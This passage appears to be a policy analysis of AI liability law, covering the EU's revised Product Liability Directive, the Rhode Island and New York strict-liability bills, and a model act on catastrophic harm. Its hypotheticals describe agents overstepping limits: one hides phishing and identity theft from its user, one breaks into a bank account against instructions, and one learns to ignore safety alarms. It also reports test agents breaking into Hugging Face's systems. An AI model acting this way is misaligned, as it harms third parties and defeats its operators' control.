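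Shortly before, nine trade associations had sent the Commission a letter asking it to exclude non-material damages and not to shift the burden of proof for all AI (CCIA Europe, *9 Associations Call for Balanced Liability Rules for Consumers and Businesses*, 2022).

The proposal was on hold while the EU negotiated the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told members of the Parliament that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. She also said she favoured regulations over directives, which member states implement in different ways. That objection wouldn't apply to the 2020 draft, which was a regulation.

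National governments were probably the larger obstacle. Another commissioner, Jozef Síkela, told the Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" from the Council, where the governments sit (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Governments that wouldn't accept easier proof of fault seem unlikely to have accepted strict liability.

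The Parliament was also no longer united. In May 2025 its internal market committee rejected the proposed directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. In December its legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

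### When the new product rules apply

The EU did adopt the other proposal, a revision of the Product Liability Directive. The revised directive, 2024/2853, explicitly covers software and AI, whereas US state courts have not settled whether software is a product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from that date onwards. The published text originally covered only products marketed after that date, but a correction brought the start forward by a day, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. An agent released in November 2026 stays under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. Developers update hosted models often, so many older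 agents may soon come under the new rules.

Less than four months before the deadline for transposing the directive, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a state has transposed it, so victims in states that miss the deadline may have to rely on older law for a while.

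### What the new rules give a victim

As in any product liability claim, the neighbours hurt by the gas explosion would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. Broadly, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Because of that requirement, the directive doesn't impose strict liability in the full sense. Suppose the agent's maker shows that the agent causes a tenth as many explosions as human caretakers do. A court might decide that the agent was as safe as anyone could expect, and the neighbours would get nothing from the maker. Complying with safety law can also help a maker argue that its product wasn't defective, though it isn't a complete defence.

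The directive does make a defect easier to prove. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a court may presume one. If the agent opened the gas valve with the burner off, the neighbours could ask the court to presume a defect because the agent obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. Once they have established a defect, the court can presume that it caused the explosion if that kind of defect typically causes explosions.

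A subtler failure would be harder to prove. If the agent had learned to ignore an alarm that often interrupted its work, the neighbours would struggle to find this in the model's weights. They can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If they still face excessive technical difficulties in proving their case, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as they show that what they allege is likely. The maker can then try to rebut this. The Finnish and Swedish draft laws describe the necessary difficulties in less demanding language, while the Danish draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from the information it holds.

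A maker can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often can't predict what their systems will do. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer that skipped a well-known test couldn't rely on it. But if no known test would have caught the agent's tendency to ignore alarms, the neighbours might lose. They might reply that everybody knew such agents behave unpredictably, and courts would then have to decide how specific that knowledge must be. Freeman and colleagues list nine states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, that have kept the defence or plan to, some of them with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft excludes it.

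The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It has no cap like the Parliament's, so an injured neighbour could recover the whole €3 million. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts people harmed by an agent with JPMorgan's customers, whom the bank leaves to bear the loss when its AI agent loses money.

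Companies can't claim under the directive because it compensates only "natural persons", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. If an AI sales agent invents a fire-safety certificate and a company's warehouse burns down, the company has to use contract law or prove fault. Under the 2020 draft, it could have claimed up to €1 million without proving fault or a defect, if the sales agent was on the list.

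A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as its manufacturer, even if it bought the model from someone else, and the model's developer can also be liable for a defective component. If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable to the victim. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other, unless the other is a very small software supplier and the two have waived such claims by contract. Germany and Slovakia have left this exception out of their drafts, and Germany's government considers it unnecessary because contract law already covers the matter. According to Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, an outside developer that substantially modifies software after release without authorisation also counts as a manufacturer.

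### The case for returning to strict liability

In July 2025 the Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study commissioned for its legal affairs committee. It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. The study found the withdrawn AI Liability Directive worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). But it also warned that withdrawing the directive would probably leave Europe with fragmented rules.

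Placing liability on a single operator is a form of channelling. Unlike under the 2020 draft, victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies had controlled the risk, but they would depend on that one operator being able to pay. If the operator is the deployer, the developer will also have less reason to be careful unless the deployer can pass some of the cost back to it.

The study uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. That definition depends largely on what people use a system for, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure, so it could miss a general-purpose agent that does serious damage during ordinary office work. The Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its liability rules. In September 2024, while the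 AI Liability Directive was still under consideration, the Parliament's research service recommended the same and discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This exposed another gap in the product directive, which probably doesn't cover a model under test because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. The 2020 draft might have covered the break-in. A developer testing its own agent is both producer and sole operator, and would have been strictly liable if the agent was on the draft's list of high-risk systems.

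That September four senior members of the Parliament called for an AI Liability Act, partly because existing rules don't fully cover training and testing, as Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reported. One was Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, so support for liability crosses party lines. His adviser Kai Zenner argues that clear rules would help businesses as well as victims. In *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, he expects them to make the risk predictable enough for insurers to price, and thinks developers are usually best placed to manage it. Insurers would need accident data, however, and the Parliament's 2020 resolution acknowledged that they had little.

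Industry representatives answer that the revised Product Liability Directive already deals with liability, according to another Euronews report (2025). Síkela pointed to both that directive and the AI Act. In October 2026, Virkkunen called the AI Act sufficient to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, according to the host of *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). These answers are persuasive when a plainly defective agent injures a person. They are much less persuasive for the company with the burnt warehouse, or for anyone harmed by an agent that wasn't defective. The AI Act allows regulators to fine developers, but Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objects that a fine doesn't compensate the victim.

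Other opponents worry about competition. Soares reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who co-led the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, told Greens and Socialists who want stricter rules that they live on a "different planet". She argued that Europe's AI companies already trail their American and Chinese rivals. But the 2020 draft applied wherever an AI system caused harm in the EU, so American and Chinese operators would have faced the same liability as European ones. Small European firms might still have found the insurance harder to afford.

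## The Rhode Island and New York bills: judging the system as if it were a person

Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, a developer must pay for harm its AI system causes if a person who did the same thing would have committed negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud or trespass) or a crime. This applies however careful the developer was. The developer is not strictly liable if the blame lies with the system's user or with a company that modified the system. Because liability depends on what the system did, the bills don't need a list of dangerous systems like the one in the European Parliament's draft, which officials would have had to keep up to date.

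Rhode Island's bill is H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced in February 2026. New York's is A8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in June 2025. Neither has become law. Both closely follow two Rhode Island bills from early 2025, H 5224 in the House and S 358 in the Senate.

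The law doesn't treat software as capable of committing a wrong, which leaves a gap in vicarious liability that the bills address. Weil (2025), who says he helped design S 358, gives an example in *The Case for AI Liability*. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities because that is the easiest way to do it, and it hides this so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. The victims might not find a careless decision by the developer to sue over, but under the bills they could base their claim on the thefts.

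### What a claimant has to prove in Rhode Island

The claimant must first show that the system's conduct caused the injury and would have been a wrong if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. If an agent that runs the heating in an apartment block opens the gas valve with the burner off and causes an explosion, the developer has to pay, because a human caretaker who did the same would be negligent. The developer is liable even if its agent causes a tenth as many explosions as human caretakers do, although that record might persuade a European court that the product wasn't defective.

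The test can also favour the developer. If the agent lights the boiler as a careful caretaker would, and gas from a hidden crack in a pipe explodes, the agent has done nothing wrong and the developer owes nothing under the bill. Liability under H 8052 therefore depends on whether the system acted with care, however careful the developer was. Aguirre's rule, which covers any harm that a system's actions cause, might well make the developer pay.

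Second, the claimant must prove that the harmful conduct was neither intended nor negligently caused by the user or any intermediary that "fine-tuned, scaffolded, or otherwise modified" the system. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights, and scaffolding is another name for a harness. This could be difficult for an injured neighbour, who has to prove that a landlord and perhaps several software firms were not at fault. The landlord will at least want to help, because it would otherwise face a negligence claim itself.

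TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, opposed H 8052 in a letter from its regional director, Gilrein (2026). The letter objects that it is exceptionally hard to trace an injury back through training data, fine-tuning and user inputs to a particular development decision. Claimants do face that difficulty under negligence law. Under H 8052, however, a claimant only has to trace the injury to something the agent did, not to the decision that made the agent do it.

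### Presuming what the system intended

Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For example, a seller commits fraud only if they make a false statement knowingly or recklessly. If an AI sales agent invents a fire-safety certificate, its developer could argue that a statistical model knows nothing and so can't commit fraud.

H 8052 rules out that argument. If a person who acted similarly in similar circumstances would probably have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the system had it too. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the particular system, such as logs showing that the agent had confused the product with another one that did have a certificate. But the developer has to persuade the jury, and if the jurors remain undecided, the presumption stands. This seems fair, because the developer has much better access than the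 buyer to evidence about how the agent works.

Gilrein wants the legislature to remove the presumption entirely. He says AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose, and that the bill would create "an unworkable legal fiction". The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), also thinks the presumption would make it significantly easier for claimants to win. They are probably right that it is a fiction and that it helps claimants. But without it, the developer of a clumsy agent would be easier to sue than the developer of a dishonest one, because claimants can prove negligence from conduct without proving intent. Courts also infer human intentions from behaviour, so the task would be fairly familiar to jurors.

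The drafting leaves a gap because crimes can trigger liability but the presumption applies only to torts. This rarely matters for theft, because taking someone's property is also a tort. For a crime with no matching tort, a claimant would have to prove the agent's state of mind without the presumption.

### An agent that collects a debt from the wrong person

Suppose a company that buys unpaid debts tells an AI agent to recover $8,000 from a man who has stopped answering letters. The agent finds his sister's bank account, guesses her password and transfers the money. The company had told the agent to use only letters and phone calls, and it checked the agent's work regularly.

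A human debt collector who guessed the sister's password and emptied her account would have committed a crime and at least one intentional tort. The court would presume intent, because nobody does this by accident. The company neither wanted the break-in nor carelessly caused it, and the developer would have to repay the sister even if it had tested the agent thoroughly.

In New York the sister would also have to prove that the model is large enough for the bill to apply and that her injury would count as harm in an ordinary negligence claim. The developer could argue that her loss was purely financial, which negligence law mostly doesn't cover. She would reply that the agent took her property. This dispute wouldn't arise under Rhode Island's H 8052, which covers "all injuries".

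PRA Group, which buys consumer debts from banks, opposes the Rhode Island bill. Writing on its behalf in *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052*, Wayland (2026) accepts that developers must be accountable but objects that the bill reaches companies outside the AI industry. She asks legislators to restrict it to high-risk applications such as frontier models.

Her worry is reasonable, because H 8052 defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one. If the debt company had fine-tuned the model on recordings of its own phone calls, it would be a developer as well as the user. Assuming the company was careful, it and the original developer would both be strictly liable to the sister. The bill doesn't specify how they should divide the $8,000, so the state's general rules on shared liability would presumably apply.

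### A bad forecast and the two defences

Suppose a coffee roaster asks an agent to forecast the price of beans. The agent predicts a steep rise, the roaster fills a warehouse, and the price falls, which costs the roaster $50,000. New York's bill gives the roaster nothing, because it protects only people who weren't using the model. In Rhode Island the roaster can bring a claim but will probably lose, because competent human analysts often get prices wrong and a wrong forecast isn't negligent in itself.

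The bills call this a "capabilities failure" and make it a defence. The developer must show that the system fell short of what the user intended or reasonably expected, but did nothing that would have been a wrong if a person had done it. The defence might fail if the agent had misread the prices because it confused two currencies, since a human analyst who made the same mistake might be negligent. Gilrein expects a lot of litigation over which failures qualify. That seems plausible, because a court could decide either way about an agent that overlooks a report of frost in Brazil.

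The other defence applies if the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Gilrein calls this unworkable for general-purpose models, because no human standard covers everything they can do. But the court needs a standard only for the function the system was performing when it caused the injury. For the forecast, that is the standard of a human price analyst. His objection is stronger for work that no human does, such as watching a million bank accounts at once for signs of fraud.

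Neither defence adds much protection against the new strict liability claim. A claimant who has proved that the agent acted wrongfully has already largely shown that it fell below the human standard and that its failure was more than a lack of ability. In New York, both defences apply only to strict liability, so they have little effect overall.

These defenses could change a great deal in Rhode Island, because H 8052 makes each one "an absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". If the developer had told the roaster that it had tested the agent on ten years of coffee prices, when it had done no testing, the roaster might be able to sue under current law for misrepresentation or breach of contract. If H 8052 became law, the developer could argue that the loss resulted from a capabilities failure and that it owed nothing on any ground. A judge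 might resist such a harsh reading, but it follows from the bill's wording, and it would leave some people worse off than if the bill had not passed.

### The bills clause by clause

The absolute defences are new in the 2026 bill. H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), provided defences only to strict liability and resembled the New York bill in most other ways. All three bills exclude defamation and make the same presumption about mental states.

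| | Rhode Island H 5224 (2025) | New York A8833 (2025) | Rhode Island H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and most versions of them | models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | any AI system |
| Who is a developer | whoever trains such a model, or fine-tunes one on a very large scale | whoever trains such a model | whoever trains or fine-tunes a model |
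| Who can claim | non-users | non-users | anyone |
| Injuries covered | those that count as harm in an ordinary negligence claim | those that count as harm in an ordinary negligence claim | all injuries |
| The developer escapes strict liability if a user or intermediary | intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
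| What the defences defeat | strict liability | strict liability | strict liability and claims under existing law |

H 8052 appears to be a hasty edit of H 5224. It dropped the definitions of "covered model" and "covered model derivative", but still uses both terms in its defences and its definition of fine-tuning. A court would probably take them to mean any AI system. Using H 5224's definitions would give two absolute defences to developers of the largest models and none to developers of small ones, which can't be what the sponsors wanted. Those definitions also had a gap, because they covered versions that cost up to $1 million to fine-tune and versions that cost more than $10 million, but apparently not a version that cost $5 million, unless someone had combined it with other software.

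Opponents objected to the bill both with and without a size threshold. TechNet's Gilrein (2025) called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and expected it to become outdated quickly. When the sponsors removed it, he complained that the bill now covered too many developers. Both criticisms have some merit. A fixed cost threshold goes out of date as training gets cheaper, much like Aguirre's limit on computing power. But without a threshold, a small start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model could be liable for "all injuries". The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) cited a company founded by two Brown University students that uses AI to improve medical billing. If the students fine-tune their model, they would count as developers, and they presumably couldn't pay a large judgment. A victim could still sue the original developer, as long as the students had been careful.

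H 8052 would also cover users, including someone whom an agent injures at home. *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025) defends protecting only non-users on the grounds that they never chose to accept the risks of frontier AI. Users can also switch to a safer rival, which gives developers a commercial reason to look after them, while the debtor's sister has no such influence. But a user can't switch products after a fatal mistake. The Business Coalition still described the 2026 bill as limited to harm to non-users, which suggests that even its opponents hadn't noticed the change.

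The bills differ in when a user or intermediary releases the developer from strict liability. Suppose newspapers have reported several cases in which debt-collecting agents broke into bank accounts. A company knows there is a small risk, takes every sensible precaution and uses the agent anyway. If the agent then steals from the sister, the company could have anticipated the theft but wasn't negligent. Under the New York bill, the developer would escape strict liability because its customer could have anticipated the theft, and the customer would escape liability because it was careful. The sister might get nothing. This gap would grow as agents' failures became better known. H 8052 closes it because only a negligent user releases the developer.

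### When the user is partly to blame

Another problem with H 8052's wording is that a user's carelessness can release the developer from strict liability, even if the user can't fully compensate the victims. Suppose the debt-collecting agent takes $2 million from 250 people. The company that used it has $50,000 in the bank and two employees, one of whom ignored an email warning about unusual logins. If a court finds that the thefts were a consequence of that lapse, the developer is no longer strictly liable. The victims can recover $50,000 from the company, but must prove the developer's negligence to get anything more. If the employee had acted sensibly on the email and the agent had still taken the money, the developer would owe the full $2 million.

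The bill doesn't specify whether a user's carelessness has to be the main cause of the harm. A court could decide that a small lapse isn't enough, but the text doesn't require it to. Joint and several liability would solve the problem of customers who can't pay damages by making the developer, rather than the victims, bear the loss.

As drafted, the bill also rewards developers for making their customers look careless. A developer could state in its terms of use that a person must approve every action, knowing that customers buy autonomous agents so they don't have to do that. After an accident, it could argue that the user was negligent for ignoring the instructions.

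The sponsors deliberately left out user misconduct. In their 2025 announcement, published by the local news site What's Up Newp, Senator Victoria Gu said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms". Existing law already makes malicious and careless users liable, but this does little for victims when the user has no money or has disappeared.

Rose (2026), a member of a Rhode Island privacy group, supported H 8052 by comparing AI systems to employees. He argued that a company can be liable when its human staff do wrong, so somebody should be liable when AI takes over their work. He overstated the problem when he said that the vendor of an AI system can't be sued, since negligence law already applies to vendors. His comparison also supports holding the company that uses the AI liable, rather than the developer. If a human collector had robbed the sister in the course of his job, the debt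 company that employed him might have had to pay. Under H 8052, the developer is liable instead, and the company is liable only if it was negligent. A business that replaced its staff with AI agents could therefore escape a liability that it used to have, unless courts extended vicarious liability to AI agents.

The Business Coalition would put more responsibility on deployers. It argues that developers have little visibility or control over how others use their AI models, while deployers are often best placed to understand the risks and monitor the results. It wants each party to be responsible for the step it controls. This is fair when someone can identify the step that went wrong. In the sister's case, the debt company made no mistake that she could identify. The developer may not have made one either, but it trained the agent that stole from her, and it can spread the cost over all its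 customers.

### A human standard for superhuman systems

A careful human is a sensible benchmark for an agent that is about as good as a human, but may be too low a benchmark for one that is much better. Suppose a self-driving system has ten serious accidents a year that no careful human driver could have avoided, each causing $2 million of harm. The developer could prevent six of them by spending $3 million a year on faster sensors.

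| | Without the sensors | With the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | $20 million | $8 million |
| Developer's cost under full strict liability | $20 million | $11 million |
| Developer's cost under the human-conduct test | nothing | $3 million |

The sensors cost $3 million and prevent $12 million of harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would fit them. Under the human-conduct test, the developer owes nothing with or without the sensors, so they only add to its costs. In New York, an injured person could still sue in negligence and argue that a reasonable company would have bought them. Rhode Island's absolute defence would block that claim too, because the system drove as well as a careful human. A claimant might answer that people with exceptional abilities are held to a higher legal standard, but the defence refers to the standard for "humans who perform the same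 function", who are ordinary drivers.

The low standard matters less for the harms from autonomous agents that worry people most. Breaking into a computer is a crime however skilfully the intruder does it, so an agent that does it better than any human would still trigger liability. The standard is weaker for accidents that only a superhuman system could prevent. These may make up a growing share of the harm over time if developers eliminate the cruder mistakes first.

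Neither bill caps damages, requires insurance or sets up a fund to deal with damage that exceeds what a developer can pay. A system that negligently helped to cause a pandemic would meet the test as easily as one that stole $8,000, but its developer could lose no more than the company was worth.

### The wider objections and where the bills stand

Gilrein also argues that liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety, but Shavell's model gives the opposite result. Under these bills, a developer could save money by training agents that steal less and make fewer mistakes. Gilrein's concern about open models is stronger. A university that publishes a model for free could be strictly liable if a stranger, acting carefully, builds an agent on it that hurts someone. The university would have earned nothing from the agent and couldn't recall the model. Liability might still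 be justified, since publishing a model that can't be recalled is a risky choice, but it would probably mean fewer open models.

Frazier thinks that differing state rules would burden AI companies, especially small ones, and wants Congress to override them. Weil replies that strict liability avoids a patchwork because it has no compliance requirements that could vary from state to state. A company could indeed sell the same agent in Rhode Island and New York, but its liability for a theft by that agent would differ between the two states if the model were small, if the victim were a user, or if the user could have foreseen the theft. Its insurer would therefore have to price the risk separately for each state.

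The Rhode Island bills have so far stalled in committee. The House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). The Senate committee did the same on 18 March with S 358, which had nine sponsors, according to BillTrack50 (2025). H 8052, which had no Senate counterpart, was also held for further study, on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI, crypto* (Castro, 2026) lists H 8052 among the AI bills that failed that session, while narrower laws on companion chatbots and on AI in therapy passed.

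New York's bill has moved even less. Bores is its only sponsor, and the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) is the bill's return to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026. Attention may now shift to Congress. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts was proposing a federal CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

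## The 2026 model bill on catastrophic harm

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) reserves strict liability for disasters. Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute wrote it as a template for US state legislatures, and the institute published it in July 2026. The Rhode Island and New York bills have no minimum loss, so under them a developer could be strictly liable for a theft of $8,000.

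The Act declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. As under Aguirre's rule, courts therefore don't have to decide whether the activity is in common use. Tsalidis instead stresses that few companies carry out the activity and profit from it. That describes AI better, since millions of people use chatbots but very few companies train frontier models.

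The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the Act, also cites how hard it is for outsiders to prove carelessness or a defect. It says that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, a practice the Act tries to stop.

### What counts as catastrophic

Harm is catastrophic if it meets any one of four thresholds.

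| Kind of harm | Threshold | Can separate incidents over twelve months add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 or more people | Yes |
| Substantial physical injury or illness | 500 or more people | Yes |
| Damage to property | more than $1 billion | Yes |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | "significant" disruption | No |

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, all four are measured per event or over any twelve months. The text of the Act doesn't allow infrastructure disruptions to be added up over twelve months, so ten minor power cuts wouldn't count as a significant one.

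For deaths and injuries, the Act adds together the harm from all of one developer's models. If a developer's chatbot gives fatal medical advice to 70 people in a year, and its coding agent causes another 35 deaths by disabling hospital computers, the total of 105 is over the threshold. If the chatbot and the agent belong to different developers, neither developer reaches it. A catastrophe under the Act can consist of many separate incidents, so a product that kills two people a week would qualify within a year.

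Under this threshold, the first family to lose someone has to prove negligence or a defect, and gains a strict liability claim only if at least 99 more people die within the twelve months. Early victims can wait for the total to rise, because the Act gives them six years from discovering an injury to sue and lets them sue as a class. But they would have to prove that the developer's models caused all 100 deaths, including those of strangers.

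The Act sets no number for the infrastructure threshold. It uses a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country, and adds assets that are just as vital to the state. An agent that shuts down a regional power grid for a day would probably meet this threshold even if nobody died, whereas one that burns down $900 million of warehouses would meet none of the four. For autonomous agents that break into computers, the infrastructure threshold may well matter more than the other three.

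Other American proposals use similar figures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US frontier AI bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damages. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would use similar thresholds to shield developers from liability.

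A rough threshold is good enough for deciding which risks a company should plan for, because nobody can forecast whether an accident will kill 95 people or 105. But the ARCH Act applies the threshold after an accident to decide whether the victims have a strict liability claim, so the exact number matters a great deal.

### Which developers are liable

A company is a "frontier AI developer" if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The 10^26 is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own number. A frontier model is one that can do tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm.

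The second half of that definition is easy to apply after a disaster, because a model that has killed 100 people is clearly capable of doing so. Courts would avoid most of the arguments about measuring autonomy and intelligence that would arise under Aguirre's rule. Developers can't look up in advance whether a model qualifies, but its status affects their liability only if it causes a catastrophe.

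The Future of Life Institute's summary describes 10^26 operations as a threshold for the model, but the Act applies it to the company. A developer that has trained one model that large is therefore also liable for smaller models distilled from it. The Act does not cover a company that has never trained a model above 5 × 10^25 operations, even if its model kills many people. This gap, like the one in Aguirre's threshold, will widen as training becomes more efficient.

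These definitions do not depend on how autonomous the AI is. A chatbot that only answers questions could trigger strict liability if its answers helped someone make a biological weapon, which is one of the institute's examples. Aguirre would probably treat that chatbot as passive and exempt it. The Rhode Island and New York bills would exempt its developer because the user intended the harm.

The ARCH Act has no such release for misuse. Courts sometimes accept that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so a developer could still argue that the terrorist, not the chatbot, caused the deaths. The Act doesn't settle this point, but its findings attribute every catastrophic harm that a model causes to the decisions of those who designed, trained and released it, which would help the victims' case.

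The Act mentions autonomy only among the defenses it forbids. A developer can't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, behaved unexpectedly or went against its design.

### The chain of development and who stays outside it

Suppose an AI agent that controls a chemical plant releases a gas that kills 120 people. One frontier developer trained the base model, and a second fine-tuned it for industrial work. A software firm built the agent, a cloud company hosted it, and the plant's owner ran it.

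| Party | Strictly liable under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Yes |
| Frontier developer that fine-tuned it | Yes |
| Software firm that built the agent | No |
| Cloud company | No |
| Plant owner | No |

The two developers form the "chain of development", which includes every frontier developer whose work on the model, or on an earlier model it came from, contributed to the harm. The chain excludes developers whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it.

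Everyone else is exempt, including resellers, suppliers of data and testing tools, ordinary users and accredited universities. The university that retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases would not be liable under the Act. A cloud company loses its exemption if it and the developer are under common control, with the same managers running the AI work day to day. Owning shares in the developer does not by itself remove the exemption.

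These exemptions apply only to liability under the Act. The victims of the gas leak can still sue the plant owner for negligence, for example if it ignored an alarm. But an owner that wasn't negligent would pay nothing, even if it chose to take the risk of letting the agent run the plant unsupervised. Aguirre would make the software firm and the cloud company strictly liable as well, and the European Parliament's draft focused on the system's operator. Tsalidis relies on developers to control the risk, for example by charging chemical plants more or refusing to serve them. This may work when the developer hosts the model and knows its customers, but it works less well when the developer sells through resellers.

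The Act also does not cover a smaller company that fine-tunes the model, because the company has never used 10^26 operations. If a start-up rather than a frontier developer had trained the agent to ignore gas sensors, the base model's developer would be strictly liable for the whole loss, unless a court decided that its contribution was too remote. Strict liability for the base developer would give victims a defendant with more money, but the start-up would have no extra reason to be careful.

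### How two developers share a loss

Frontier developers in the chain are jointly and severally liable. Suppose the leak also causes $2 billion of property damage, and a court finds the base model's developer 40% responsible and the developer that fine-tuned it 60%. Their shares are $800 million and $1.2 billion, but the fine-tuning developer can pay only $300 million.

| | Under the Act | If each developer owed only its own share |
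|---|---|---|
| First developer pays | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Second developer pays | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Victims are left without | nothing | $0.9 billion |

The victims can collect the full $2 billion from the first developer. That developer can then claim $1.2 billion in contribution from the second. It recovers $300 million, so it bears the other $900 million on top of its own share.

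The court would set the percentages by considering how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how far each shaped the model's deployment, and how close each one's actions were to the accident. These factors can conflict. For example, the first developer might have supplied nearly all the model's knowledge of chemistry, while the second introduced the behavior that caused the leak. The victims would not have to wait for the developers to settle this dispute.

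The rule gives the first developer a strong reason to check its partners' finances before letting them build on its model. It could require the second developer to hold reserves or to promise to reimburse it in full. The Act permits such a promise between two frontier developers.

The contribution clause mentions only "other responsible developers". The first developer would have to use the state's general law on shared liability to recover anything from a careless plant owner or start-up. Victims would still not be fully compensated if neither developer had enough money. If the first could pay only $1 billion, victims would receive $1.3 billion of the $2 billion.

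### The five-year rule for open-weight models

The bill would make a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. For example, a developer might publish weights in March 2027, and in 2030 a stranger might remove the safeguards and use the model to help spread a virus that kills 300 people. The developer would have to pay if such misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which it probably was, since people often remove safeguards from published models.

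If the deaths came in April 2032, the five-year rule would no longer apply. The victims might still have a claim, because the Act's general rule has no time limit and its chain of development expressly includes companies that publish weights. The Future of Life Institute's summary suggests that liability is meant to end after five years, but the Act doesn't state that the special rule replaces the general one.

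If it does replace it, companies that publish weights are treated more leniently than companies that keep their models on their own servers, which remain liable indefinitely, even for unforeseeable harm. This seems the wrong way round, because a company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall published weights. The best argument for a time limit is that newer models will probably have overtaken a five-year-old one, so it adds little danger. But a slow misuse project could outlast the limit, and the existence of newer models wouldn't help someone harmed in the sixth year.

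The foreseeability condition also brings back part of the difficulty of proving negligence. Victims would need to show what a developer could have predicted at the time of release, and the best evidence may be in the developer's unpublished tests.

### Contracts that make customers pay

Developers already use contracts to pass some liability on to their business customers. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement requires customers to cover the company's legal costs and any damages (to "indemnify" it) when outsiders bring claims related to the applications those customers build. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the same for claims related to the data customers put in, or to uses that break Anthropic's policies, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, or breach of the law or the agreement. The clause on inputs may cover many claims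 involving agents, since most of what an agent does starts with a customer's instructions.

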